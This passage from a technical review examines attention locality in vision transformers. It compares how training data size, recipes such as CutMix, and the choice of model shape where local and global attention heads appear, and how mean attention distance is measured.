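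Xie and colleagues added two measurements that help interpret the upper layers. The first was how much the heads of a layer differ in where they attend. In the supervised model and MoCo v3, these differences almost disappeared in the last three layers, while in SimMIM they stayed large throughout. The upper heads of the first two models were therefore global and had nearly the same attention patterns.

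The second was a test of whether a model needs its last layers. It removed between two and eight layers from the end of a supervised Swin model and fine-tuned the rest on new tasks. The shortened model located people's joints in photographs more accurately than the full model and estimated depth about as well, so the late layers were of little use or even harmful for these two tasks. Models trained by reconstruction showed no such benefit. The test removed whole layers, including their MLPs, and the tasks depend on precise location, so it can't show that global heads are useless for naming what is in an image.

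### Recent models

DINOv3 combines a training task for the whole image with one for individual patches. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues trained a ViT-L/16 with a version of this recipe on ImageNet-1k. The model's mean attention distance was shortest around layer 11 of 24, then increased across much of the rest of the network. The low point is a little under halfway up, within the range of relative depth where Walmer and colleagues found the dip in 12-layer models.

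They also trained models that started with four layers and gained four more at a time, each new group starting as a copy of existing layers. The finished models had 24 layers, like the ordinary model, and had seen the same number of images, but their most local phase came around layers 3 to 6. A simple classifier trained on the model's output reached 83.7% on ImageNet for one of the grown models and 83.4% for the ordinary one, and the grown model was also better at labelling the regions of an image. So where the local layers fall depends partly on how training proceeds, and a good model can have them in different places.

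Growing an MAE in the same way produced a more striking pattern, a cycle that repeated every four layers. In each group of four, the first layer had long attention distances, the third had the shortest, and distances began to increase again in the fourth. The ordinary MAE had no such regular cycle. The cycle persisted when training continued to ten times the usual length, even though the copied layers had become less similar by then. Local and global layers are never far apart in this model, so "lower layers are local and higher layers are global" is the wrong description at almost any depth.

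The evidence on DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, is less direct. *Beyond the Doors of Perception* (2024) sorted attention by content rather than distance. In a task of comparing two pairs of objects, attention within single objects peaked in the fourth layer, attention between the objects of a pair in the ninth, and attention between pairs in the last. This order resembles a widening of scope, but it doesn't translate into pixels, because attention within a large object can span more pixels than attention between two objects that are close together.

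All types of attention also spiked in DINOv2's first layer. The study suggests this may be because the model was trained on images of 518 by 518 pixels and its position information had to be resized for images of 224 by 224. The same problem could affect any measurement of attention distance at an image size not used in training, so the first layer of such a plot deserves particular caution.

*RADIO1D* (2026) compares the content of the tokens in DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, a model that learns from images and captions. In DINOv3, neighbouring patches had similar tokens, which indicates strong local structure. SigLIP 2 had much less local structure, and three of its tokens, at the same positions in every image, acted as summaries of the whole picture. If many patches attend to those three tokens, a head's mean attention distance will depend heavily on where the tokens are. This evidence is not enough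 to classify SigLIP 2 as local or global.

### How far each half of the claim holds

The published plots broadly support the first half of the claim, that lower layers mix local and global heads. This holds for models trained with labels, captions, altered views or hidden patches, and for patch sizes from 8 to 32 pixels. The main exceptions are the large models that Raghu and colleagues trained on ImageNet-1k alone, whose lowest layers lacked local heads. The claim does not imply that the lowest layers are the most local, and in many models the most local layers are between a quarter and half of the way up. A plot of only the first two layers will miss them.

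The second half of the claim, that all heads in the higher layers are global, applies much less widely. It describes plain vision transformers trained with labels, captions or altered views well, provided that "higher" means the last few layers. It fails for MViT and, in most of the published measurements, for MAE, BEiT and SimMIM. Vision transformers don't need all-global final layers to work, since the same ViT-B/16 architecture can end with only global heads or with a mixture of local and global ones. The training task strongly influences which of these occurs.

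## Testing whether more training data makes the lower heads local

The claim that large models need a lot of data to learn local heads comes from one comparison. Raghu and colleagues found local heads in the two lowest layers of ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14 after training on JFT-300M, but not after training on ImageNet-1k alone. ViT-B/32 had them in both cases.

All of these distances came from ImageNet validation images, so the choice of test images can't explain the difference. But the plots leave out the middle layers, including the depths at which Walmer and colleagues found attention most local in other models. A ViT-L/16 trained on ImageNet-1k could have many local heads in those middle layers and still produce the same plot. The plots therefore support a narrower finding, that these two large models lack local heads in their first two layers when trained on ImageNet-1k alone.

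### Data relative to capacity

ViT-B/32 has local heads after training on 1.3 million images, so local heads don't always require hundreds of millions. The number of images needed seems to depend on the model's capacity, roughly how many parameters training can adjust, which is how *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* interprets the result. A plausible reason is that a larger model can fit a small set of images in more ways, many of them without local attention. More images rule out the solutions that work only on the smaller set.

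ViT-B/32 is a weak test of this idea because it differs from the two larger models in patch size as well as capacity. D'Ascoli and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training DeiT models of different sizes on ImageNet-1k, with the same patch size and number of layers. The first layers of DeiT-B (86 million parameters) were less local than those of DeiT-Ti (6 million), with clearly longer attention distances.

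This comparison is also limited because d'Ascoli and colleagues averaged the distance over all the heads in a layer. DeiT-B has 12 heads per layer and DeiT-Ti has 3. A higher average could mean that DeiT-B has no local heads in its first layers, or that it has a few local heads among many global ones.

### What else changed with the data

Raghu and colleagues chose their models on the basis of the results of Dosovitskiy and colleagues, who published different training settings for the two collections. For ViT-L/16 they were as follows:

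| | ImageNet-1k alone | JFT-300M |
|---|---|---|
| Different images | 1.3 million | 303 million |
| Passes through the collection | 300 | 14 |
| Images seen, counting repeats | about 390 million | about 4.2 billion |
| Categories | 1,000 | about 18,000 |
| Base learning rate | 0.003 | 0.0004 |
| Weight decay | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Dropout | 0.1 | none |
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 76.5% | 87.1% |

With JFT-300M, the model trained on almost 11 times as many images, counting repeats, and made almost 11 times as many weight updates, since the batch size was the same. It trained on each image 14 times instead of 300. More updates could produce local heads by giving them longer to develop. Fewer repeats could produce them by preventing overfitting, in which a model learns details that identify individual training images. Overfitting is plausible here because ViT-L/16 scored below the smaller ViT-B/16 when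 both trained on ImageNet-1k.

The label sets could also matter, because distinguishing 18,000 categories may require finer detail than distinguishing 1,000, and fine detail is often local. Weight decay, which pulls a model's weights towards zero during training, could have an effect too, because small weights spread attention more evenly.

None of these settings prevents local heads by itself, because ViT-B/32 developed them on ImageNet-1k, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues list the same ImageNet settings for every model size. A setting could still affect a large model more than a small one. So the comparison shows that something about training on JFT-300M gives large models local heads in their first layers, but it doesn't show that the number of images is responsible.

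Patch size also affects attention distance. *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) trained two versions of ViT-B on ImageNet, one with 1×1-pixel patches and one with 2×2-pixel patches. The 1×1 version was more local in its early layers. If the same holds for larger patches, the smaller patches of ViT-L/16 should make it more local than ViT-B/32, but on ImageNet-1k it was less local. Patch size would then have made the observed difference smaller, though a result for 1×1 and 2×2 patches may not extend to 16×16 and 32×32.

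### ViT-B trained on collections of different sizes

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *ViT-P*, tested the effect of data size more directly. They pre-trained ViT-B on datasets of different sizes, fine-tuned each copy on the small images of CIFAR, and measured the attention distance of every head. Models pre-trained on less data had lower accuracy and fewer local heads. Even after pre-training on ImageNet-1k, the first two layers lacked local heads. Longer training did not change the pattern, so Chen and colleagues ruled out underfitting. This result also makes the extra weight updates on JFT-300M a less likely explanation.

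This result appears to conflict with the ViT-B/32 plots. Both studies measured a model with about 86 million parameters trained on ImageNet-1k, but only Raghu and colleagues found local heads in the first two layers. Model size relative to the amount of training data can't explain the difference, because both are the same in the two studies.

Chen and colleagues used 16-pixel patches in their other ImageNet experiments. If they did so here, their model had 196 patches, compared with 49 in ViT-B/32. With fewer positions, a model may more easily learn from limited data which patches are neighbours. This is only a guess, and it predicts the opposite of the result for one-pixel and two-pixel patches. The training recipes may also have differed, which can have a large effect on locality.

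In *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images*, Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues (2022) took a DeiT-S trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on medical images. Its early layers still mixed local and global attention, which makes it less likely that fine-tuning on CIFAR erased existing local heads.

A ViT-B may also normally lack local heads in its first two layers, since the dip that Walmer and colleagues found began only around layer 3. In that case, the ViT-B/32 result could be the unusual one. Comparing ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32 after training both on ImageNet-1k with the same recipe would show whether patch size causes the difference. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained both models this way, so the test would need no new training if the weights still exist.

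### Medical images, synthetic images and three-dimensional shapes

Matsoukas and colleagues also trained DeiT-S without any ImageNet images, on five medical collections:

- 3,662 photographs of the retina
- 10,239 mammograms
- 25,331 pictures of skin
- 224,316 chest X-rays
- 327,680 images of lymph node tissue

To give these models a reasonable start, their weights were initialized randomly with the same mean and variance in each layer as the weights of a model trained on ImageNet. Attention was global throughout the network in every case.

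Matsoukas and colleagues then copied the actual ImageNet weights into the first few layers and used random weights for the rest. After fine-tuning, the copied layers had a mix of local and global attention, and the layers above them had mainly global attention. They concluded that the medical collections were too small for the model to learn local attention on its own.

Their data fit that conclusion but don't isolate the effect of the number of images. Training on the largest medical collection, about 90 times the size of the smallest, produced no local attention either, so any threshold for this model must be above that size. D'Ascoli and colleagues found that DeiT-S does have short attention distances in its lower layers after training on the 1.3 million images of ImageNet-1k. But ImageNet also has far more categories and more varied pictures than a collection of tissue samples with two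 labels, and the two groups used different training recipes.

Attention can also become more local without more training images. *Locality Guidance for Improving Vision Transformers on Tiny Datasets* (2022) added a second training task designed to make local patterns easier to learn. On CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training images, models trained with this task had shorter attention distances and higher accuracy than the same models trained without it.

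The available evidence on synthetic images describes what the model attends to rather than how far its attention reaches. *Can Vision Transformers Learn without Natural Images?* (2021) pre-trained vision transformers on computer-generated fractals and found that they attended to the fractal patterns and not to the empty background. A head that does this can have a short or long mean distance, depending on the pattern's size.

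The trend with data size also appears outside images. Romanelis, Fotis and colleagues (2023), in *ExpPoint-MAE*, studied transformers for point clouds, which represent an object as a set of points in three dimensions. Each token stands for a small group of neighbouring points, and the attention distance is the distance between group centres. They trained a 12-layer model to reconstruct hidden groups, first on 41,000 shapes from the ShapeNet collection and then on those shapes plus 43,000 from CC3D. With ShapeNet alone, every head in the first two layers was global, but with both collections this was true only of the first layer.

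Doubling the data therefore moved local heads one layer down. However, the added shapes also differed in kind, being detailed computer-designed objects from arbitrary categories. Training apparently made the same number of passes over each collection, so the larger one also meant about twice as many weight updates.

Romanelis and colleagues also trained the model on both collections with MoCo, which learns from altered views of the same shape, and this version did not learn to attend locally. The amount of data needed for local attention may therefore depend on the training task, which fits the evidence from images that the task influences where local heads appear.

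### Parameters per training image

The table lists the image models from most to fewest parameters per training image, a rough measure of capacity relative to data. For the two DeiT-S models, the last column is based on layer averages, not individual heads.

| Model | Training images | Parameters per image | Measured by | Local attention in the lowest layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-1k | 490 | Raghu and colleagues | No |
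| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-1k | 240 | Raghu and colleagues | No |
| DeiT-S | Lymph node tissue | 84 | Matsoukas and colleagues | No |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet-1k | 66 | Raghu and colleagues | Yes |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-1k | 66 | Chen and colleagues | No |
| Small ViT, 2.4 million parameters | CIFAR-100 | 60 | *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* | Only with CutMix |
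| DeiT-S | ImageNet-1k | 17 | d'Ascoli and colleagues | Yes |
| ViT-H/14 | JFT-300M | 2 | Raghu and colleagues | Yes |
| ViT-L/16 | JFT-300M | 1 | Raghu and colleagues | Yes |
| ViT-B/32 | JFT-300M | 0.3 | Raghu and colleagues | Yes |

The results at both ends of the table fit the capacity explanation. Models with fewer than 20 parameters per image have local attention in their lowest layers, while models with more than 200 do not. Between 60 and 84 the results are mixed, so other factors must also matter. One is CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another. It produced local heads in the small model without extra images.

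The measure is crude because it doesn't account for patch size, the number of passes, the labels or how varied the images are. A pattern across ten models from five studies is also much weaker evidence than a single experiment that changes one factor at a time.

### Early local heads and accuracy

Raghu and colleagues suggest that early local information is important for strong performance. This is a claim about cause and effect, which their plots can't establish because the plots are based only on attention weights.

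Models with local heads in their early layers aren't always more accurate. Among models trained on ImageNet-1k alone, ViT-L/16 reached 76.5% accuracy without local heads in its first two layers, while ViT-B/32 reached 73.4% with them. ViT-L/16 also benefits from smaller patches, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of local heads.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues reported that JFT-300M also raised the accuracy of ViT-B/32, from 73.4% to 80.7%, though Raghu and colleagues described its improvement as limited. This gain is about 70% as large as that of ViT-L/16, even though ViT-B/32 already had local heads without the extra data. Much of the benefit of JFT-300M must therefore come from something other than making the lower heads local.

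One likely source is the middle of the network. Raghu and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the output of each layer, using ten labelled images per class. In the large models, classifiers on the middle layers were about 30 percentage points more accurate when the model had been trained on JFT-300M rather than ImageNet-1k. Better early attention might contribute to this gap, but so might any other part of the lower and middle layers.

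Experiments that build locality into a model are more informative. d'Ascoli and colleagues added a positional component to the attention of the first ten layers and compared two starting points, one that imitated a convolution and one that did not. Training could then change the attention freely. Trained on all of ImageNet-1k, the model reached 82.2% accuracy with the convolutional start and 81.4% without it. Trained on a tenth of the images, it reached 59.7% with the convolutional start and 56.9% without it. Starting with local attention thus helped more when data were scarce.

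In a similar model that also started with local attention but was trained on the full collection, the first layer moved strongly away from local attention during training, while the second stayed more local. Local attention may therefore be most useful as a starting point for learning, but that does not imply that a finished model needs local heads in its lowest layers.

Chen and colleagues also found that built-in locality helped with a small training set but made no useful difference with a large one. They added a trainable term to each attention score before the softmax. It started at 0 inside a window around the query and −100 outside it, and training could weaken this restriction. Window sizes ranged from 3 by 3 patches to the whole image. On CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training images, the method raised the accuracy of ViT-B from 76.5% to 80.6%. A version with the trainable term but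 without the initial windows reached 78.6%, so about half of the gain came from the term itself. On ImageNet-1k, which has 1.3 million training images, a version of the method scored 82.1%, compared with 82.3% for an ordinary ViT-B/16.

### Lower layers trained on 3% of JFT-300M

Another result from Raghu and colleagues seems to contradict the claim that lower layers need a lot of data. They trained ViT-L/16 and ViT-B/32 on subsets of JFT-300M and compared each layer with the same layer of a model trained on the full dataset. With only 3% of the images, the lower layers were very similar to those trained on the full dataset. The higher layers needed much more data to reach that similarity, especially in ViT-L/16.

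The comparison used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which scores how similarly two layers represent the same set of images. For each layer, the method makes a table of the similarity between every pair of images, based on the layer's output. It then centres the two tables, so that their rows and columns average zero, and computes

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\langle K', L' \rangle}{\lVert K' \rVert \, \lVert L' \rVert} ,$$

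where $K'$ and $L'$ are the centred tables. The numerator multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results, and the denominator divides out their sizes. Two layers score 1 if they place the same images close together and the same images far apart, even if the individual numbers in their outputs are different.

Most of the contradiction disappears when the percentages are converted to numbers of images. Three per cent of JFT-300M is about 9 million images, seven times as many as in ImageNet-1k. For ViT-L/16, this lowers the number of parameters per image from about 240 to 34. Local heads could well appear between 1.3 million and 9 million images, in which case both results would be correct. The plot's caption gives a more conservative figure of 10%, or about 30 million images, which would widen this range.

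High CKA also doesn't prove that the heads attend in the same way. A layer's output depends on the skip connection and the MLP as well as on attention, so two models could represent images similarly in their lower layers but have quite different attention distances. Testing whether 9 million images are enough for local heads requires measuring those distances.

### The missing experiment

Two existing sets of models come close to a proper test of data size. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained vision transformers on random subsets of 9, 30 and 90 million JFT images, keeping the settings, labels and kind of image the same. The CKA study used models trained on 3% and 10% of JFT, which match the two smaller subsets, so both studies may have used the same models. Measuring attention distances in these models would take little compute, but it would not show what happens below 9 million images, where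 the change probably occurs.

d'Ascoli and colleagues covered smaller amounts. They trained DeiT-S on 5%, 10%, 30%, 50% and 100% of the images in each ImageNet-1k class, and increased the number of passes so that every model saw the same total number of images. The model trained on 5% of the data went through it 6,000 times. Accuracy rose from 34.8% to 79.9% as the fraction grew, but they did not report attention distances for the separate fractions.

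A full test would combine the two designs and run as follows.

1. Choose one architecture, preferably ViT-L/16, since the reported effect is strong there, and fix one training recipe.
2. Take nested subsets of one collection, so that each contains all the images of the next smaller one, with every category represented in the same proportions. ImageNet-21k would work and is public. Subsets of 0.4, 1.3, 4 and 14 million images would cover the range in which local heads probably appear.
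3. Train each model for the same number of weight updates. Smaller subsets then involve more repeats, so a second series should hold the number of passes fixed instead. If local heads depend on the number of different images, they should appear with the larger subsets in both series.
4. Repeat every run with at least three random seeds, to show how much the number of local heads varies by chance.
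5. Measure every head in every layer on the same held-out images, with rescaled rows, and divide by the uniform baseline.

Repeating the series with ViT-B/16 would test the role of capacity. If local heads depend on capacity relative to data, they should appear in ViT-B/16 with fewer images than in ViT-L/16, at roughly the same number of parameters per image. If they appear in both models at the same subset size, the number of images matters regardless of capacity. If neither model changes across the subsets, the difference between ImageNet-1k and JFT-300M must come from the labels, the kind of image or the training settings.

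## Holding the data fixed and changing the training recipe

Changing the training recipe can give a vision transformer a very local head without extra images. In *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, Santiago Toledo and Martínez trained a small model from scratch with and without three common additions to the recipe. The model has 2.4 million parameters and 8 layers of 8 heads, and divides every image into an 8 by 8 grid of patches. They trained it separately on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (50,000 small photographs each, in 10 and 100 classes) and on Tiny-ImageNet (100,000 photographs in 200 classes), and held out a fifth of the images for validation.

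On CIFAR-100, Santiago Toledo and Martínez trained models with all eight combinations of three additions to a plain recipe, keeping the architecture, optimiser and learning-rate schedule the same. The plain recipe only crops and flips the images at random. AutoAugment distorts the training images with combinations of geometric and colour changes that an automated search selected. CutMix pastes part of one image into another. Label smoothing moves some of the target probability, here 5%, from the correct class and spreads it over all the classes.

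### How CutMix works

Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, introduced the method for convolutional networks. For two images $x_A$ and $x_B$ with labels $y_A$ and $y_B$, the new training example is

$$\tilde x = M \odot x_A + (1-M) \odot x_B, \qquad \tilde y = \lambda\, y_A + (1-\lambda)\, y_B .$$

The mask $M$ is 0 inside a randomly placed rectangle and 1 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. $\lambda$ is the share of the combined picture that comes from the first image. If $\lambda$ is 0.75, a patch half as wide and half as high as the image is taken from a cat picture and covers part of a dog picture, and the label becomes 75% dog and 25% cat.

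Santiago Toledo and Martínez propose that CutMix rewards local features because the model must classify each image from only a part of it. Another possible reason is that, in an image combining a dog and a cat, a head that averages over the whole image mixes patches from both animals, while a head that attends near the query usually stays within one.

Comparing CutMix with two related methods would help distinguish between these explanations. Cutout blanks out a rectangle without pasting anything in, so it should also produce local heads if partial views are the cause. Mixup blends two whole images, so it should produce them if any mixing of images is enough. Santiago Toledo and Martínez suggest both comparisons as future work.

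Earlier research on CutMix only loosely supports their explanation. Yun and colleagues found that CutMix helped convolutional networks locate objects, raising accuracy on one ImageNet localisation test from 46.3% to 47.3%. But locating an object is different from attending to nearby patches, and one of the aims of CutMix was to make the network use the whole object, not just its most distinctive part.

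Park, Yun and Chun (2022), in *A Unified Analysis of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation*, derived mathematically how CutMix and Mixup differ. Both methods act approximately like a penalty on how strongly the model's output responds to pairs of pixels. The weight of the penalty for pixels $j$ and $k$ is

$$a_{jk} = \mathbb{E}\left[(1-M_j)(1-M_k)\right] .$$

For CutMix, this is the probability that both pixels fall inside the pasted rectangle. When $\lambda$ is 0.75, it is about 0.25 for adjacent pixels and 0 for pixels more than half the image apart. For Mixup, it is 0.0625 for every pair. CutMix therefore treats short-range relations differently from long-range ones, but the theory doesn't predict that attention will become local. A heavier penalty on nearby pairs might even make the model rely on them less.

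### Eight recipes on CIFAR-100

The table gives distances as fractions of the grid diagonal. In this unit, the uniform baseline is 0.418 and neighbouring patches are 0.101 apart.

| Additions to the plain recipe | Accuracy | Shortest distance of any head | Shortest as share of baseline | Longest distance of any head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.53% | 0.316 | 76% | 0.588 |
| Label smoothing | 49.19% | 0.315 | 75% | 0.463 |
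| AutoAugment | 55.22% | 0.254 | 61% | 0.436 |
| AutoAugment, label smoothing | 55.60% | 0.210 | 50% | 0.449 |
| CutMix | 55.12% | 0.021 | 5% | 0.427 |
| CutMix, label smoothing | 55.11% | 0.024 | 6% | 0.492 |
| CutMix, AutoAugment | 60.34% | 0.009 | 2% | 0.481 |
| All three | 63.38% | 0.008 | 2% | 0.482 |

The most local head had a mean attention distance of at most 0.024 in every model trained with CutMix and at least 0.210 in every model trained without it. Adding CutMix to an otherwise identical recipe made this distance 13 to 28 times smaller. The models trained with CutMix still had global heads, since the longest mean distance in each was above the uniform baseline.

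Santiago Toledo and Martínez conclude that AutoAugment has no independent effect on locality, and they call its shortest distance of 0.254 nearly identical to the plain recipe's 0.316. But that is a drop of a fifth, and AutoAugment also lowered the shortest distance from 0.315 to 0.210 in the models with label smoothing, from 0.021 to 0.009 in those with CutMix, and from 0.024 to 0.008 in those with both. All four drops could be chance, but a small effect of AutoAugment is at least as plausible as none. Label smoothing had no consistent effect.

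The shortest distances are so small that these heads can hardly be gathering information from neighbouring patches. Attention to any patch other than the query's own covers a distance of at least 0.101, so a head with a mean distance of 0.008 must keep at least 92% of its patch attention on the query's own patch. Santiago Toledo and Martínez at one point describe this head as concentrating on a few adjacent patches, which is incompatible with that bound. A head that spread its attention evenly over the 3 by 3 block around each query would have a mean distance of about 0.10.

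A head that attends only to the query's own patch moves no information between patches. It transforms each token separately, as the MLP does, so it resembles a 1 by 1 convolution more than a filter that detects edges across a neighbourhood. Other heads in the same layer may behave more like such a filter, but the layer's shortest mean attention distance doesn't describe them.

The model trained with the plain recipe also had an unusual head, with a distance of 0.588, well above the baseline. If every query attended only to the same corner patch, the distance would be 0.553, so this head must favour patches far from the query, wherever the query is. The model therefore learned something about distance from the plain recipe, even though it developed no local heads.

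### How firm the CutMix result is

Santiago Toledo and Martínez trained each model from only one random seed, so they can't measure how much the shortest distance varies by chance. The eight combinations partly make up for this, because CutMix is present in four runs and absent in four. If CutMix had no effect and four of the eight models happened to develop a very local head, those four would be exactly the CutMix models only one time in 70.

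The runs could also differ in length. Training stopped once validation accuracy had not improved for 20 passes through the data, and additions that reduce overfitting usually delay stopping. Longer training could give local heads more time to develop. But AutoAugment should also delay stopping, and it raised accuracy just as much without producing a very local head. Training length is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap.

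A more serious limit is that each shortest distance comes from one head out of 64, so it would look the same whether one head or twenty had become local. For the model with all three additions, a map of every head shows short distances across the whole first layer, so more than one head changed in that model. Counting the heads whose distance is below some fixed fraction of the baseline would make the eight recipes easier to compare.

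The effect was much smaller on the other two collections, where Santiago Toledo and Martínez compared only the plain recipe with the full one. (On Tiny-ImageNet, the full recipe used random colour changes instead of AutoAugment.)

| Collection | Accuracy, plain recipe | Accuracy, full recipe | Shortest distance, plain recipe | Shortest distance, full recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 78.46% | 84.84% | 0.317 | 0.199 |
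| CIFAR-100 | 48.53% | 63.38% | 0.316 | 0.008 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 34.89% | 41.92% | 0.301 | 0.244 |

On CIFAR-10, the most local head had a mean attention distance of 48% of the uniform baseline. That is more than it would be if attention were spread evenly over the 5 by 5 block around each query, which covers over a third of the image. On Tiny-ImageNet, the most local head was at 58%. Neither model had a head as local as those that CutMix produced on CIFAR-100.

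These two results don't show that CutMix caused even the smaller shifts. On CIFAR-100, AutoAugment and label smoothing without CutMix lowered the shortest distance to 0.210, close to the 0.199 on CIFAR-10 with all three additions. The two datasets have the same number of images at the same size, so the number of classes or of images per class may influence how CutMix affects attention.

Rangwani, Mondal and colleagues (2024), in *DeiT-LT*, give another reason to doubt that CutMix is enough. They used CutMix and Mixup to train a ViT-B on a 12,406-image version of CIFAR-10 in which some classes have far fewer examples than others. They measured attention distances on images from the rarest classes and described the model as relying on global features in its first two layers. This model has about 36 times as many parameters as the small one and was trained on less than a third as many images,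 so its size may have outweighed any effect of CutMix.

Heads in the first two layers did become very local when the same architecture also learned to imitate a convolutional network. However, the size of this difference is uncertain. Rangwani and colleagues based their measurement on code by Sayak Paul, a co-author of the Keras tutorial, so they may also have left out the rescaling.

### Local heads in DeiT and ConViT

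DeiT is the best-known vision transformer trained with CutMix on ImageNet-1k alone. In *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020) kept the architecture of the original vision transformer but heavily revised the training recipe. They added CutMix, Mixup, label smoothing, random distortions and random erasing, removed dropout, and cut weight decay from 0.3 to 0.05. DeiT-B reached 81.8% on ImageNet, against 77.9% for the original ViT-B/16. They did not measure DeiT's attention distances, but two other groups did.

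Xie and colleagues found local heads in the lower layers of a DeiT, the supervised ViT-B they compared with models trained on hidden patches. d'Ascoli and colleagues also found local attention early in a trained DeiT when they averaged its attention maps over 100 images. In the first layer, most heads attended mainly to the query patch and its immediate surroundings, while the heads in the tenth layer had long-range attention.

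DeiT-B, with 86 million parameters, therefore learned local heads from 1.3 million images. This fits the CutMix result, but the training recipe differs from the original in about ten ways, any of which could be responsible. Touvron and colleagues also trained a DeiT-B without CutMix, which reached 80.0% accuracy. Measuring attention distances in that model would test the effect of CutMix at a realistic scale.

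ViT-B/32 developed local heads when trained on ImageNet-1k alone with the original recipe, which did not include CutMix, according to the comparison by Touvron and colleagues. CutMix can therefore be at most one of several causes of local heads.

ConViT, the model that d'Ascoli and colleagues built to start with local attention, approaches the question from the other side. In its first ten layers, each head combines two sets of attention weights:

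$$A_{ij} = (1-g)\, A^{\text{content}}_{ij} + g\, A^{\text{position}}_{ij} .$$

The first set depends on the content of the patches and the second only on their relative positions. Before training, the positional part of each head concentrates on a different nearby offset, as in a convolution. Each head learns its own gate $g$, a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.73. Training can make a head less local by lowering the gate or widening the positional part.

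Attention distances grew in all ten layers during training, so ConViT moved away from its local start, but it still ended up more local than DeiT. In the small version, the gates fell to about zero in layers 6 to 10, while some heads in layers 1 to 5 kept high gate values. The tiny version used position up to layer 4 and the base version up to layer 6, so the larger models kept using position in more layers.

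DeiT and ConViT are broadly similar in that lower layers keep some local attention and upper layers rely more on content. But the first layer is among the most local in DeiT, whereas in ConViT it started local and became much less so during training. ConViT used the same training recipe as DeiT, including CutMix, which suggests that CutMix does not always favour a local first layer. The distance is an average over nine heads, though, so one or two may have remained very local.

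### Accuracy with and without local heads

CutMix alone and AutoAugment alone raised the small model's accuracy on CIFAR-100 by almost the same amount, to 55.12% and 55.22%, but only CutMix produced a strongly local head. Across the whole experiment, CutMix added an average of 6.4 percentage points and AutoAugment 6.6, each calculated from the four pairs of runs that differ only in that addition.

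This result shows that accuracy can improve a lot without local heads, so high accuracy is weaker evidence that a model has them. A very local head is also weaker evidence of high accuracy, because two of the models that had one scored about 55%, no better than the two models that used AutoAugment without CutMix. The two most accurate models both had very local heads, so a correlation remains, but they were also the only two that combined CutMix with AutoAugment.

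The experiment doesn't settle whether local heads are useful. CutMix may improve accuracy by making early attention local, while AutoAugment improves it in some other way. Or the local heads may be a side effect of CutMix and contribute nothing. The eight accuracies and distances fit both explanations, so choosing between them requires intervening on the heads themselves.

Rangwani and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that local attention explains why their model, trained to imitate a convolutional network, does better on rare classes. Accuracy on the unbalanced CIFAR-10 rose from 62.6% for the ordinary ViT-B to 87.5% for their best model. But the model also learned from the convolutional network's predictions for every training image, which could help with rare classes regardless of attention distance. d'Ascoli and colleagues found that imitating a convolutional network made DeiT-S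 more local and raised its accuracy from 79.8% to 80.9%, but that gain is hard to attribute to local attention for the same reason.

A version of ConViT provides better evidence that local attention can be useful. D'Ascoli and colleagues froze the attention in the first ten layers at its starting values, so only the MLPs in those layers could learn. With a convolutional start, this model reached 78.6% accuracy on ImageNet, close to the 79.1% of a comparable DeiT whose attention was free to learn. With a random start, it reached only 73.7%. When trained on a tenth of the images, the frozen convolutional version reached 54.3%, compared with 47.8% for DeiT. Fixed local attention in ten layers can thus nearly match learned attention on the full dataset and outperform it when data are scarce. But ConViT is built around local attention, so the result doesn't show how much an ordinary vision transformer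 depends on the local heads it has learned.

A recipe can also change where heads attend while accuracy falls slightly. Nozawa, Lin and Ng (2026), in *Training Vision Transformers to Focus*, trained a ViT-L/16 on ImageNet-1k without labels, using DINOv2 with two extra objectives. The first objective trained the model to match the output of a slowly updated copy of itself. The copy processed a crop of the image, while the model processed the whole image using only the last-layer heads that attended most to the cropped region. The second objective did the same for the area outside that region.

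Heads that had mostly attended to the centre of the image came to specialise in different regions. The overlap between the model's attention and the true outline of objects rose from 63.7% to 67.3% on one test, while classification became slightly worse. The attention maps are for the CLS token, so they can't be converted into attention distances. But the results show that a more focused spatial pattern can help a model with one task and not another, so whether local heads go with better performance may depend on the task being measured.

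## Checking where a head actually attends

In all the comparisons so far, a head counts as local or global based only on its mean attention distance. Very different attention patterns can have the same mean distance, so readers also need to look at the patterns themselves.

### Three pairs of heads with matching distances

Take the 14 by 14 grid of ViT-B/16, with patches 16 pixels wide, and six artificial heads.

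A head that attends evenly to all patches has a mean attention distance of 116.5 pixels, the uniform baseline. If all of a head's queries attend to one fixed patch, the distance is between 86 and 161 pixels, depending on where the patch is. For a patch in the third row and fourth column, it is 117 pixels, so a head that averages the whole image and a head that copies one patch to every position can have almost the same mean distance.

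Suppose one head gives half of each query's attention to the query's own patch and spreads the other half evenly over the grid. Only the evenly spread half adds distance, so the head has a medium mean attention distance of 58 pixels. Suppose another head attends only to a ring of eight patches, each two steps from the query along one axis and three along the other. Each patch is $\sqrt{13} \approx 3.61$ patch widths away, which is also 58 pixels. The ring head never attends to the query's own patch, which gets half the attention in the first head.

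A head that attends evenly to the four patches bordering the query has a short mean attention distance of 16 pixels, and so does a head that attends only to the patch directly to the query's left.

Two further measures help to tell such heads apart. The attention offset is the distance from the query patch to the centre of mass of its attention. In the notation of the distance formula, with rescaled weights $\tilde A_{ij}$, patch positions $\mathbf{p}_i$ and patch width $s$,

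$$\mathbf{c}_i = \sum_j \tilde A_{ij}\,\mathbf{p}_j , \qquad O = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i s\,\lVert \mathbf{c}_i - \mathbf{p}_i \rVert .$$

Attention entropy measures how widely a head spreads its attention, whatever the distance. *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* divides it by its largest possible value, so that it runs from 0 (all attention on one patch) to 1 (even attention):

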